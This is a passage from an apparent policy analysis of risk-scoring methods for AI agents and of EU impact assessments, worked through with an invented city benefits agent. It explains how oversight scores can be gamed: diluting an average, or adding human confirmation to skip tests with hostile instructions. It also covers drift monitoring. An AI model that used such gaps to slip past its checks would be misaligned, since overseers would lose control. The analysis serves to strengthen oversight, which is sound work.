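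Multiplying the levels is a mistake because the numbers only show an order. In this example, level 4 could be 100 times as likely as level 2, rather than twice as likely. Mantelero's method avoids multiplication by using words and tables, but it still puts quite different risks in one category. Whichever method the city uses, it should keep the estimated number of cases next to the rating, and group scenarios that harm the same people before applying a cut-off.

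### AURA and the problem with averages

Some newer risk scores are specifically for agents. AURA (Agent aUtonomy Risk Assessment; Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) is a program that rates an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. It breaks the agent's work into single actions and looks at the context of each, such as whether a website is trustworthy. It then scores each action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions of risk. A language model can do the scoring, and a person can correct the scores.

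AURA first averages each dimension's scores over the relevant contexts, giving more weight to those that matter more. If s is this average for a dimension and u is the dimension's weight, the overall score is:

100 × (u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₙsₙ) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest sample bands in which the program automatically approves actions scoring below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and refers those above 60 to a person.

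They also compared 11 governance frameworks and found that the most common dimensions were accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy and human oversight. Suppose the benefits agent is about to send the letter that reveals the woman's address. The action scores 0.95 for privacy and 0.1 for each of the other four, and all five have equal weight. The total is 1.35, so the overall score is 100 × 1.35 ÷ 5, or 27. Under the sample bands, the program would approve the letter.

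With only four dimensions, the score would have been just over 31 and the program would have applied safeguards. An organisation could therefore get a dangerous action approved by adding a dimension on which the action is harmless.

Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address this with an optional concentration measure in AURA, which shows how unevenly the risk is distributed. It equals 200 times the standard deviation of the scores. Here the scores have an average of 0.27 and a variance of 0.1156, so the standard deviation is 0.34 and the concentration is 68 out of 100. When the overall score is low but the variance is high, they recommend a targeted review of the outliers, which would lead a reviewer to privacy in this case. Users can also add rules, such as one that sends any high privacy rating to a person.

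The concentration measure works only if someone has enabled it. The sample bands depend on the average alone, and Satta Chiris and Mishra do not specify how high the concentration must be to trigger a review. The measure also becomes less sensitive when the dangerous dimension has little weight. One weighting they suggest is 50 per cent for general dimensions, 40 per cent for field-specific dimensions and 10 per cent for action-specific risks. Under this weighting, if an action-specific risk scored the maximum of 1 and everything else scored 0.2, the overall score would be 28 and the concentration only 48.

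AURA's memory could repeat such a mistake because the program reuses an old score when a new action exactly matches an earlier one. It can also stop asking about low-risk actions a user has consistently approved, although Anthropic's experiment showed how easily people approve dangerous ones. As a simple remedy, the city could apply a limit to each right's score before calculating any average.

### Scores based on autonomy and tools

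Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for banks and other financial institutions that use many agents. It has three inputs:

- Impact (I) is the largest financial or operational harm the agent could cause, from 1 to 10.
- Autonomy (A) ranges from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.
- Tool complexity (T) is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for actions that cannot be undone. It cannot exceed 20.

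The formula is R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T, with a maximum of 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top tier, and those that score below 15.2 are in the lowest.

The limit on T keeps a large number of tools from inflating an agent's score too much. In a simpler formula without it, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools would score 32, while an agent that values collateral would score 29. Under the actual formula, the indexer scores 9.2 and the collateral agent 15.8. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj write that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but their proof shows only that tools cannot lift an agent out of the lowest tier if the rest of its score is close to zero.

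The benefits agent is a counterexample. Suppose it has an impact of 8 and, in the automatic configuration, an autonomy of 5. Its two external registers have a weight of 1 each, letters have a weight of 5 because they count as irreversible, and suspensions have a weight of 2.5 because they count as reversible, so T is 9.5. The score is 24 + 3.8 = 27.8, which is in the middle tier. Access to two more read-only registers would raise the score to 28.6 and put the agent in the top tier.

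If a caseworker confirms every suspension, the agent's autonomy for suspensions falls to 1 and its score drops to 8.6. Any agent with an autonomy of 1 is in the lowest tier, because even the highest impact and the most tools give a score of only 6 + 8 = 14. Top-tier agents have to pass tests with hostile instructions, but agents in the lowest tier need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. The city could therefore skip the tests with hostile instructions because a caseworker has to confirm each suspension, even if that caseworker approves nearly everything.

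The impact rating leaves out harm to rights. A letter that gives no reasons costs the city nothing, so it could rate 1.

### OWASP's AIVSS

OWASP, which also publishes the top-ten list of agent risks, takes a different approach in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It starts with a security flaw's severity on CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scale for software vulnerabilities, and adds points for agent features that could make the flaw worse.

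There are ten such features, including autonomy, tools, memory and the ability to modify itself. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The calculation has two steps:

1. Extra risk = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
2. AIVSS = (CVSS score + extra risk) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to do so, and 0.5 if no method is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

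Suppose a flaw in the tool that translates the city's letters has a CVSS score of 5.3 and lets an attacker use the agent to suspend payments. If the agent's feature scores add up to 5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, the extra risk is 2.3 and the AIVSS score is 7.6, or "high". Confirmation by a caseworker would lower the autonomy score from 1 to 0, but the AIVSS score would fall only to 7.1, which is still high. The same change took the benefits agent from near the top of Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale to the lowest tier. Treating confirmation as a partial safeguard as well would lower the AIVSS score to 5.9, or "medium", but would count the confirmation twice.

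OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent, because the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning. Yet the formula adds up ten ratings that are no more precise. It also compresses the results. In nine of the project's worked examples, CVSS scores from 5.3 to 9.4 become AIVSS scores from 8.3 to 10.0, and seven of the nine are rated "critical". All nine examples assume weak safeguards. With strong safeguards, even the worst possible flaw would score 6.7, which counts as only medium.

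The score's breakdown by feature may be more useful than the total. If most of the score comes from the agent's features, OWASP advises limiting its autonomy, tools or memory as well as fixing the flaw.

AIVSS is a poor measure of harm to rights because it depends on CVSS, which rates damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. In one worked example, a leak of internal company data counts as a low loss of confidentiality, partly because the attacker did not get everything. By that standard, disclosing one woman's address would score very low. The duplicate payslip would get no score unless someone classified it as a security flaw.

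### Has anyone validated these scores?

There seems to be no published study that scored a group of agents and then checked whether those with higher scores caused more harm.

| Score | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AURA | One illustrative case, a web agent that fills in forms |
| Recursive Governance | A simulation of 17 invented agents |
| AIVSS | Worked examples with ratings chosen by the project team |

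In the AURA example, an agent about to create an account on an untrusted website scores 58, so it stops to confirm the email address and verify the user. The example shows how the program is supposed to work, but not whether 58 was the right score. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj used a simulation to test how failures spread between connected agents and whether a monitor detects changes in the agents' reasoning. They supplied the impact and autonomy ratings themselves, so the simulation cannot confirm that the formula ranks agents correctly.

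OWASP's version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the agent's features, then applied the threat multiplier. It gave a score of about 8.7 to an example in which an attacker misuses an agent's tools. Version 0.8 gives the same scenario 9.9, almost entirely because the formula changed. The lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, also came from agreement within the project, and OWASP intends to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work. OWASP is also developing a decision tree to use alongside the score, which would take users from questions about a flaw to a recommended response.

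The city could run a small validation of its own. Staff who do not know the outcomes could score 30 past faults in its benefits software, using only what the city knew when each fault appeared. The city could compare the resulting ranking with how many people each fault harmed and how badly. It should also change each weight slightly and check whether the order changes. If the revealed address falls from first place to tenth when the weight for privacy drops from 25 to 20 per cent, the ranking depends more on the choice of weights than on the agent.

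## Impact assessments required for high-risk systems

EU law provides for three assessments of a high-risk system like the invented city's benefits agent. The AI Act requires risk management from the provider and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from certain deployers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) from the organisation that decides why and how to use people's data. No law obliges the city to use AURA, AIVSS or any other risk score.

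| | Risk management (AI Act, Article 9) | FRIA (AI Act, Article 27) | DPIA (GDPR, Article 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The provider | Public bodies and some private deployers | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data |
| When | Throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates | Before any high-risk use of personal data, with reviews |
| Which risks | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Harm to the people affected by this deployer's use | Risks to people's rights and freedoms from the use of their data |
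| Which authority hears of it | Authorities can demand the documents | The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority | The data protection authority, if a high risk would remain |
| In the invented case | The software company | The city | The city |

The GDPR has applied since 2018. The two duties under the AI Act were due to start in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as public benefits. One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

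### The provider's risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to assess risks continuously. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for the intended purpose and for foreseeable misuse, and revise the estimates as customers report problems. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups.

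The provider must remove or reduce risks through design where possible. It must add controls for risks it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be acceptable.

The duty in Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. The software company can stop its agent from counting a payslip twice, but it cannot shorten the city's queue of complaints. It could therefore comply with Article 9 without assessing the delay that causes a family to lose its flat.

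### Who has to do a FRIA

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers one deployer's use of a system. Article 27 requires it from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply.

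Many high-risk uses fall outside this group. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, but a private company that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do a FRIA unless it provides a public service. A city that used the same software to hire caseworkers would have to do one.

### The six elements of the assessment

Article 27(1), points (a) to (f), lists what a FRIA must contain. The benefits agent, when configured to suspend payments itself, illustrates each requirement.

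- **(a) The process.** The deployer describes the work in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose. The city would describe the monthly review from the register query to the suspension, including what happens when a recipient replies. A description that stopped at the agent's decision would leave out the complaints office.
- **(b) Period and frequency.** The city plans to run the agent all year and review each of the 40,000 recipients once a month, which makes 480,000 reviews.
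- **(c) The people affected.** The deployer identifies the categories of people and groups its use is likely to affect in the specific context. Recipients and applicants are obvious. Their children and partners also depend on the money, and people with two employers face a higher risk of the payslip error.
- **(d) The specific risks of harm to those people.** The deployer has to take account of the information the provider supplies with the system. The company might report no wrongful suspensions in 6,000 test runs. The city would have to work out that this still allows up to 240 a year, and add what it knows about its recipients' savings.
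- **(e) Human oversight.** The deployer describes how it will carry out the oversight measures in the provider's instructions for use. The city would state who can reverse a suspension, during which hours, and how many cases each caseworker handles.
- **(f) What happens if a risk becomes real.** This includes internal governance and complaint mechanisms. The city could promise an emergency payment within a day and name the manager who can switch the agent off.

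The list mostly requires descriptions. It does not expressly require the deployer to rate each risk, test whether an interference with a right is proportionate, or abandon a system whose risks are too high. A city could record 240 possible wrongful suspensions, describe its complaints office and complete all six points without preventing a single suspension. The city would still have to respect the Charter and national benefit law, but would need a method such as Mantelero's to find out whether it does.

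### Notification, updates and the draft template

The duty applies to the first use of the system. According to the article text published by the law firm Mishcon, a deployer may in similar cases rely on one of its earlier FRIAs or on an assessment by the provider. If the deployer considers that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information. The city would have to do this if it extended the agent to housing support, because the process and the people affected would change.

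The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. This is only a notification, so the city does not have to wait for an answer. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. Most of that database is public, but a recipient may learn little about a particular risk from a summary.

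Deployers will have to use an official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The European Commission announced a draft on 16 November 2026 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with FRA's help, and its questions follow the elements of Article 27(1) in order. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers have to do a FRIA, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations.

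The AI Office also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems and set 4 December 2026 as the deadline for expressing interest. It wants a balance of sectors, countries and organisation sizes. After adopting the template, the Commission plans to offer it as an automated online tool.

The trials could show whether deployers understand the questions and how long they take to answer. Having two teams fill in the template for the same system would be more informative, since nobody has yet shown that assessors would agree. Other methods can still be useful when a form is mandatory. The city could use the Catalan authority's software to work out its ratings and then enter the reasons in the official template.

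### The data protection assessment

An organisation needs a DPIA when its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It always needs one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so the city would need one for the benefits agent.

In a DPIA, the organisation describes how and for what purposes it will use the data, judges whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks, and sets out measures against them. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask the officer for advice. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can stop the project. In these respects the DPIA is stricter than the FRIA.

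Under the AI Act, a FRIA complements a DPIA that already meets some of the FRIA's requirements, so the city would not have to describe the same registers twice. The 64-page Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines both assessments in one document. It starts with a shared description of the data, the AI system and the organisations involved, followed by a check of whether each assessment is necessary.

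Mantelero found that, in practice, assessors pay little attention to rights other than data protection, so a DPIA alone could miss much of the harm. The headings of the Catalan template suggest how this can happen. Its section on necessity and proportionality has nine parts, of which most deal with data protection principles such as accuracy and storage limits, and one deals with risks to people.

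In the payslip case, an assessor using such a list would probably record an inaccurate income figure and propose a way to correct it. The family's rent and the deadline for objecting would come up only if the assessor took the part on risks to people seriously. Point (d) of the FRIA makes them harder to overlook because it starts from the people affected.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has its own method, HUDERIA, for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 and planned to add a more detailed model with practical tools. The method is guidance for states that join the Council's treaty on AI, and they are free to use another.

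HUDERIA has four parts:

1. In the context-based risk analysis, the organisation examines the system and its setting for risk factors, and decides whether AI is suitable at all and how thorough the assessment should be.
2. In the stakeholder engagement process, it identifies the people affected and decides how to involve them.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, it judges how severe and how likely the effects on rights are.
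4. In the mitigation plan, it tries first to avoid harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position, and finally to compensate them.

The first and last parts of HUDERIA make explicit some steps that the six FRIA points leave implicit. In the first, the city would have to consider whether it needs an agent that suspends payments or only one that flags doubtful cases. In the last, the mitigation plan, it would have to look for ways to prevent a wrongful suspension before relying on repayment. HUDERIA's scope is also wider, because it covers systems that weaken democratic control without harming an identifiable person. But organisations can ignore it unless national law or a funder makes it compulsory.

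### Standards for assessments

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could benefit or harm individuals, groups and society. It covers when an organisation should do an assessment, who should approve it, and what to record about the system, its data and its foreseeable misuse. Because it contains recommendations instead of requirements, an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it. Following it does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

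The draft European standard prEN 18228 could have more legal weight. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes it as supporting Article 9. If the Commission lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers. They can still show compliance in other ways.

Under the draft standard *AI Risk Management*, the provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies hazards and risk scenarios, estimates and evaluates the risks, tests the system, adds controls and judges the overall residual risk. After the sale, the provider collects information from the system's use and acts on it. This order is close to the one that suits agents, although the standard covers all kinds of AI systems.

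The definition of harm in the 2014 ISO/IEC safety guide does not include rights. The draft adds any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person suffers no loss or never learns of it. Read literally, this includes interference the law allows, so the benefits agent's lawful income checks would count as harms and the provider would have to explain why they are acceptable. An annex discusses how to set acceptability criteria for rights.

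The draft standard requires objective criteria but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. One software company might accept any rate of wrongful suspensions below that of human caseworkers, while another might accept no more than half the caseworkers' rate. Both could comply with the standard, so a city comparing their products would have to read their criteria as well as their results. Leaving the level open is understandable in a standard that covers every kind of AI system, but it lets a private company make a political decision.

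The draft is not finished. The European consultation ran from 7 May to the end of July 2026. In Germany, consultation on the German and English version ended later, on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft's catalogue entry gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, which would leave providers eight months before their duties begin. That date may slip. As European Parliament Research recounts, the standards bodies missed deadlines for the whole set of standards in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

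Another concern is that some affected groups may have less influence over the drafting than others. The European Trade Union Confederation has worked on prEN 18228, partly because employers will use high-risk systems at work, but welfare recipients have fewer organisations with the time and money for standards committees. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

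### What organisations do in practice

The best evidence of current practice is FRA's December 2025 study, which covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden (FRA, 2025). The systems included tools for judging job applications, deciding who qualifies for a disability pension and assessing how well children read. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, the study included 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts.

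Most providers knew about the risks to privacy and of discrimination, but no provider or deployer assessed rights in a structured way. FRA also found that measures against risks were fragmented and had not been proven effective. This affects points (e) and (f) of a FRIA, because an organisation can describe a safeguard accurately without knowing whether it works.

In some cases, people who worked with the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk, and so would have made different decisions about whether to start a FRIA. Many were waiting for guidance, but several expected the Act to help them build better systems and to make competition fairer, since their rivals would have to meet the same requirements.

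The interviews cannot show how common any practice is across the EU. Organisations that agree to talk to a rights agency may well be more interested in rights than those that refuse, so practice elsewhere could be worse. Practice might also improve considerably once organisations have a template and an authority that reads the results.

FRA also held a few focus groups and interviews with people whose rights such systems affect. These covered education, employment and law enforcement, so the study has no comparable evidence from people who receive benefits.

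FRA concludes that self-assessment works only if independent bodies with enough money, staff and expertise in rights oversee it. This seems right, because the organisation doing the assessment usually wants to use the system. Mantelero's note for EU-funded research includes a modest version of this check, with one questionnaire for the researchers and another for the reviewers of their project.

### Involving the people affected

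The GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they use, or their representatives, "where appropriate", but Article 27 of the AI Act has no such requirement. *Proposing PaFRIA* points out that the Act suggests involving stakeholders only in Recital 96. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties. The paper proposes a participatory process that deployers could use to fill the gap.

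In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer organisation CECU also calls for active participation that affects the result, and for transparency so that outsiders can check how organisations carry out the duty. CECU considers the FRIA a step forward but criticises its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The Danish Institute for Human Rights and the law organisation ECNL also include consultation with affected groups in their guide to FRIAs.

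One argument for involving the people affected is that they know things the organisation does not. A recipient can explain that a month without €600 means borrowing from a neighbour, or that nobody answers the complaints line before noon. Another is fairness, since people should have some say over a system that can stop their income. Their participation also makes it harder for an organisation to rate every risk as low without anyone objecting.

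If the city invites recipients only at random, it can miss people in uncommon situations. Suppose 240 recipients a year, or 0.6 per cent, are in hospital when an important letter arrives. A random group of 48 recipients would have only about a 25 per cent chance of including even one of them, while a hospital social worker may have seen dozens of such cases. This is a good reason to invite representatives as well. The draft standard prEN 18228 allows for these "proxies", which include advocacy groups, legal representatives and independent experts. But they can have interests of their own, so they should not replace the recipients.

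Even a well-chosen group will miss some problems. The draft standard treats people's perceptions as relevant but not decisive in judging whether a system interferes with their rights, and gives covert surveillance as an example of an interference they may not notice. Recipients could not have told the city that the agent requests more payslips from foreigners than from nationals, because each recipient sees only their own letters.

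The main objection is the expense and delay. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, notes the many calls in 2025 to simplify EU rules for the sake of competitiveness. A consultation takes staff time, may need interpreters and can delay a system that would help people. If the benefits agent would pay new applicants within a day instead of a month, delaying it by three months would harm those who applied during that time.

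The direct cost would be small for the invented city. Six meetings with eight people each, at €50 a person, would cost €2,400. Adding 100 hours of staff time at €60 an hour and €600 for interpreters brings the total to €9,000, or about 23 cents per recipient. A town with 400 recipients might need almost the same meetings and would then pay about €22.50 per recipient.

Small towns that use the same agent could share the cost by holding joint meetings and exchanging findings. Each would still have to check the local facts, because an emergency payment that arrives within a day in one town might take three weeks in another. Larger cities have less of an excuse to avoid the cost. Asking 48 people about its letters would cost the invented city less than repaying 16 wrongly suspended monthly payments of €600.

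## Whether agents fit the assessments made for high-risk systems

Critics of the AI Act argue that its assessments suit products with a single purpose, a clear maker and stable behaviour, and that agents have none of these. Nannini and colleagues find versions of this view in much of the legal scholarship on agents. The argument has four premises:

1. The duty to assess depends on a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose agent may lack.
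2. The assessment covers a fixed process, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs.
3. The deployer has to judge risks using information that the model company and the system's provider hold.
4. The deployer does the assessment before first use, but the agent's behaviour can change afterwards.

Each premise concerns a separate gap, so the argument can succeed against one part of the assessment and fail against another.

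### Agents without a single purpose

An agent sold for suspending welfare payments is plainly a high-risk system. But a company that sells an assistant for "office work" might conclude that the high-risk duties do not apply, because it has not mentioned benefits, jobs or credit.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject this conclusion. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising shows the system sorting job applications.

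A provider could still keep its assistant out of the high-risk category by consistently excluding high-risk uses, even if it suspects that some customers will ignore the restriction. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that, under the draft, foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues say that companies selling general agent platforms can either exclude sensitive uses both by contract and by technical means, or build for the strictest duties that a foreseeable use would trigger. Technical blocks probably protect people better than contract terms, since a caseworker in a hurry is unlikely to check the contract.

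The European Commission also wants to prevent providers from avoiding the rules by dividing an agent into harmless-looking parts. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, they count as one system, and the draft explicitly extends this to agents that work through linked actions. For example, the Act lists detecting duplicate documents as a "narrow procedural task", which can be exempt from the high-risk rules, but in the invented case of the benefits agent, a missed duplicate payslip stops a family's income.

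The three other grounds for exemption are improving work that a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier decisions, and preparing for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their economic situation or reliability, is never exempt.

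The draft is unclear about how far agents can use these exemptions. One paragraph treats linked actions as a whole only if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Another, which refers to the wrong paragraph for an explanation, seems to deny the exemption to any AI system that is part of an agentic system. Read literally, it could deny the exemption to a tool that turns scanned forms into text merely because an agent uses it. The first paragraph's narrower approach makes more sense.

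Human involvement does not change the classification either, so the benefits agent is high-risk whether or not a caseworker confirms its suspensions. The person's role matters only when it helps show that the system's own task is minor. This seems right, because a provider could otherwise avoid its duties by adding a confirmation button, and human approval is an unreliable safeguard.

These answers depend on draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline for comments. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret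 the Act authoritatively. But national authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### Steps that nobody planned in advance

In a FRIA, the city can describe its monthly review, but it cannot list everything the agent might do during that review. An agent that chooses among four actions at each of ten steps could follow more than a million different sequences.

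The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend avoids this problem because it lists, in no particular order, what the agent can do and whom this affects. They argue that the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the inventory's contents and the agent's area of use, and much less on its internal design. The duties for an agent that summarises meetings can be very different from those for one that screens job applications, even if both run on the same software.

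Part of the inventory for the benefits agent might look like this:

| External action | Data | Connected system | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up someone's income | Name, employer, wages | Income register | Recipient and partner |
| Ask for more evidence | Address, case file | Letter service | Recipient |
| Suspend a payment | Income figure, benefit limit | Payment software | Recipient and children |
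| Save a note about an employer | Findings from earlier reviews | Shared case notes | Every recipient who works there |

A description of the monthly review would probably omit the last action, saving a note. The note changes nothing for the person under review, but it can affect all their colleagues in later months.

An inventory of single actions can miss harm that comes from a combination of them. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment although each of its tools worked properly. The city would therefore have to add rules about the order and combination of actions, such as the 14-day wait from its hazard analysis.

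Nannini and colleagues would also arrange the inventory in four levels so that it can be used while the agent is running. In the city's case, the area is public benefits, the process is the monthly review, the type of decision is a suspension, and the single action is suspending one family's payment on one day. Each action inherits the risks and legal duties recorded at the levels above it. Software combines these with current information, such as the model's confidence and the situation of the person affected, to decide how much human oversight the action needs. It might let one suspension go ahead and be checked later, but hold another for a caseworker.

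This kind of oversight is a proposal, and Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no existing software fully provides it. It could also fail in the payslip case, because the agent may be very confident in the doubled income.

Delegation makes the inventory harder to complete. Suppose the benefits agent passes an overpayment to a debt collection agent, which writes to the recipient's employer. The employer then learns that the recipient receives welfare, although the benefits agent's inventory doesn't list letters to employers. Nannini and colleagues note that the international standard on AI impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, has no method for following effects through a chain of agents. The city could require an inventory for every agent that receives work from its own agents.

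The premise about fixed processes is therefore a good objection to an assessment that describes only the office routine. It is a weaker objection to one that lists the agent's possible actions, because the list stays the same even when the order of the actions varies. Article 27 does not expressly require such a list, so the city would have to ask the software company for it.

### Information held by other companies

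The software company knows which tools it has connected to the agent but may know little about how the model was trained or tested, and the city knows less than the company about both the tools and the model.

The AI Act requires some of this information to pass down the chain. Model providers must supply technical documentation. According to European Parliament Research, the rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025, more than two years before the duties for systems like the benefits agent. According to Nannini and colleagues, a company that builds an agent must obtain the model's documentation and include its known limitations in the company's own risk management. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly.

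Suppose the model company has found that its model often misreads photographed documents. The software company should learn this from the documentation, test the agent on photographed payslips and tell the city what it found. The city could then send such payslips to a caseworker. If the software company reports only an average error rate for all documents, the city won't learn that photographed payslips are a particular problem.

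Model providers, at the top of this chain, can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. The Code covers training data, copyright, safety testing and "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. European Parliament Research explains that the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but that only harmonised standards give a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

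Much of the Code concerns the model company's own organisation. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one commitment requires providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This may make the model safer, but the city cannot learn from it how often the benefits agent will misread a payslip.

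A software company that adapts a model does not necessarily become responsible for it. Under Commission guidelines that Nannini and colleagues describe, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The threshold is not legally binding. A company that trains the model further on a few thousand benefit letters would fall far below it and would still depend on the model company for information about the original model.

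Public information about agents is also sparse. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which fewer than 20 per cent of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10 per cent reported external safety evaluations. Developers may tell customers more than they tell the public, so these figures do not show what a city could learn when buying an agent.

A contract can fill many of the gaps in a deployer's information. Before buying the agent, the city could require its action inventory, test results for each type of document, access to its logs and notice of any change of model. A large city has more power to insist on this than a small town, though towns could buy jointly. Many deployers do lack information, but it often exists and the law gives them some help in getting it.

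### Behaviour that changes after the assessment

Behavioural drift is a change in an agent's behaviour after deployment, caused by memory, new tools, new data or a new underlying model. It is the hardest of the problems to reconcile with the Act, because it can make a good assessment wrong without anyone noticing.

The closest legal concept is substantial modification. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

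Nannini and colleagues apply this to three kinds of change:

- **Planned adaptation.** An agent may choose between documented tools or look up information during a session. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- **Further learning.** If the model continues to train on the city's cases, the result may be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it.
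- **Unplanned drift.** The agent may find new ways to combine its tools, or its saved notes may gradually change how it treats people. It is hard to decide whether and when such a change becomes substantial.

Unplanned drift fits badly with EU product law, which assumes that changes are separate events. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a person who makes a substantial change to a product's software can take on the manufacturer's duties. When an agent drifts, there may be no update, no date of change and nobody who changed it. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

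However, the Act does not rely entirely on the first assessment. Providers must continue to manage risks, build logging into high-risk systems and monitor them after sale. Deployers must monitor the systems in use and update their FRIAs. Together, these duties could deal with much of the problem. But a city that never measures the agent's behaviour will have no reason to think anything has changed, and so will not update its FRIA.

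Nannini and colleagues argue that, to track drift, a provider must at least save the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals and continually compare the agent's behaviour with the results of the original assessment. In their view, departures beyond a set limit must trigger a reassessment. They also say the provider needs a written procedure for deciding whether a change counts as a substantial modification.

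If the agent handles a case one way in January and another way in June, the difference may be due to chance. Testers can check this if both versions were saved, by running each many times on the same 1,000 cases and comparing the results.

They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. A provider that cannot detect when an agent leaves the limits within which it was safe cannot show that the agent is still accurate, robust and under effective human oversight. They add that researchers have not yet developed adequate methods for evaluating drift in systems with several agents.

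The reasoning is persuasive, but not every such agent is illegal today. Nannini and colleagues call their conclusion the current legal position, yet the requirements for systems in listed areas apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a company could sell such an agent without breaching those requirements, although it and its customers would still have to comply with other laws, such as the GDPR. A court might also accept reasonable monitoring that misses some small changes, because the Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

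It also matters whether drift is "untraceable". Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that measured three kinds of drift in systems with several agents. The agents' performance did not decline steadily, so a yearly check could miss a sudden fall. But the study suggests that providers can trace at least some drift if they check often enough.

### The benefits agent

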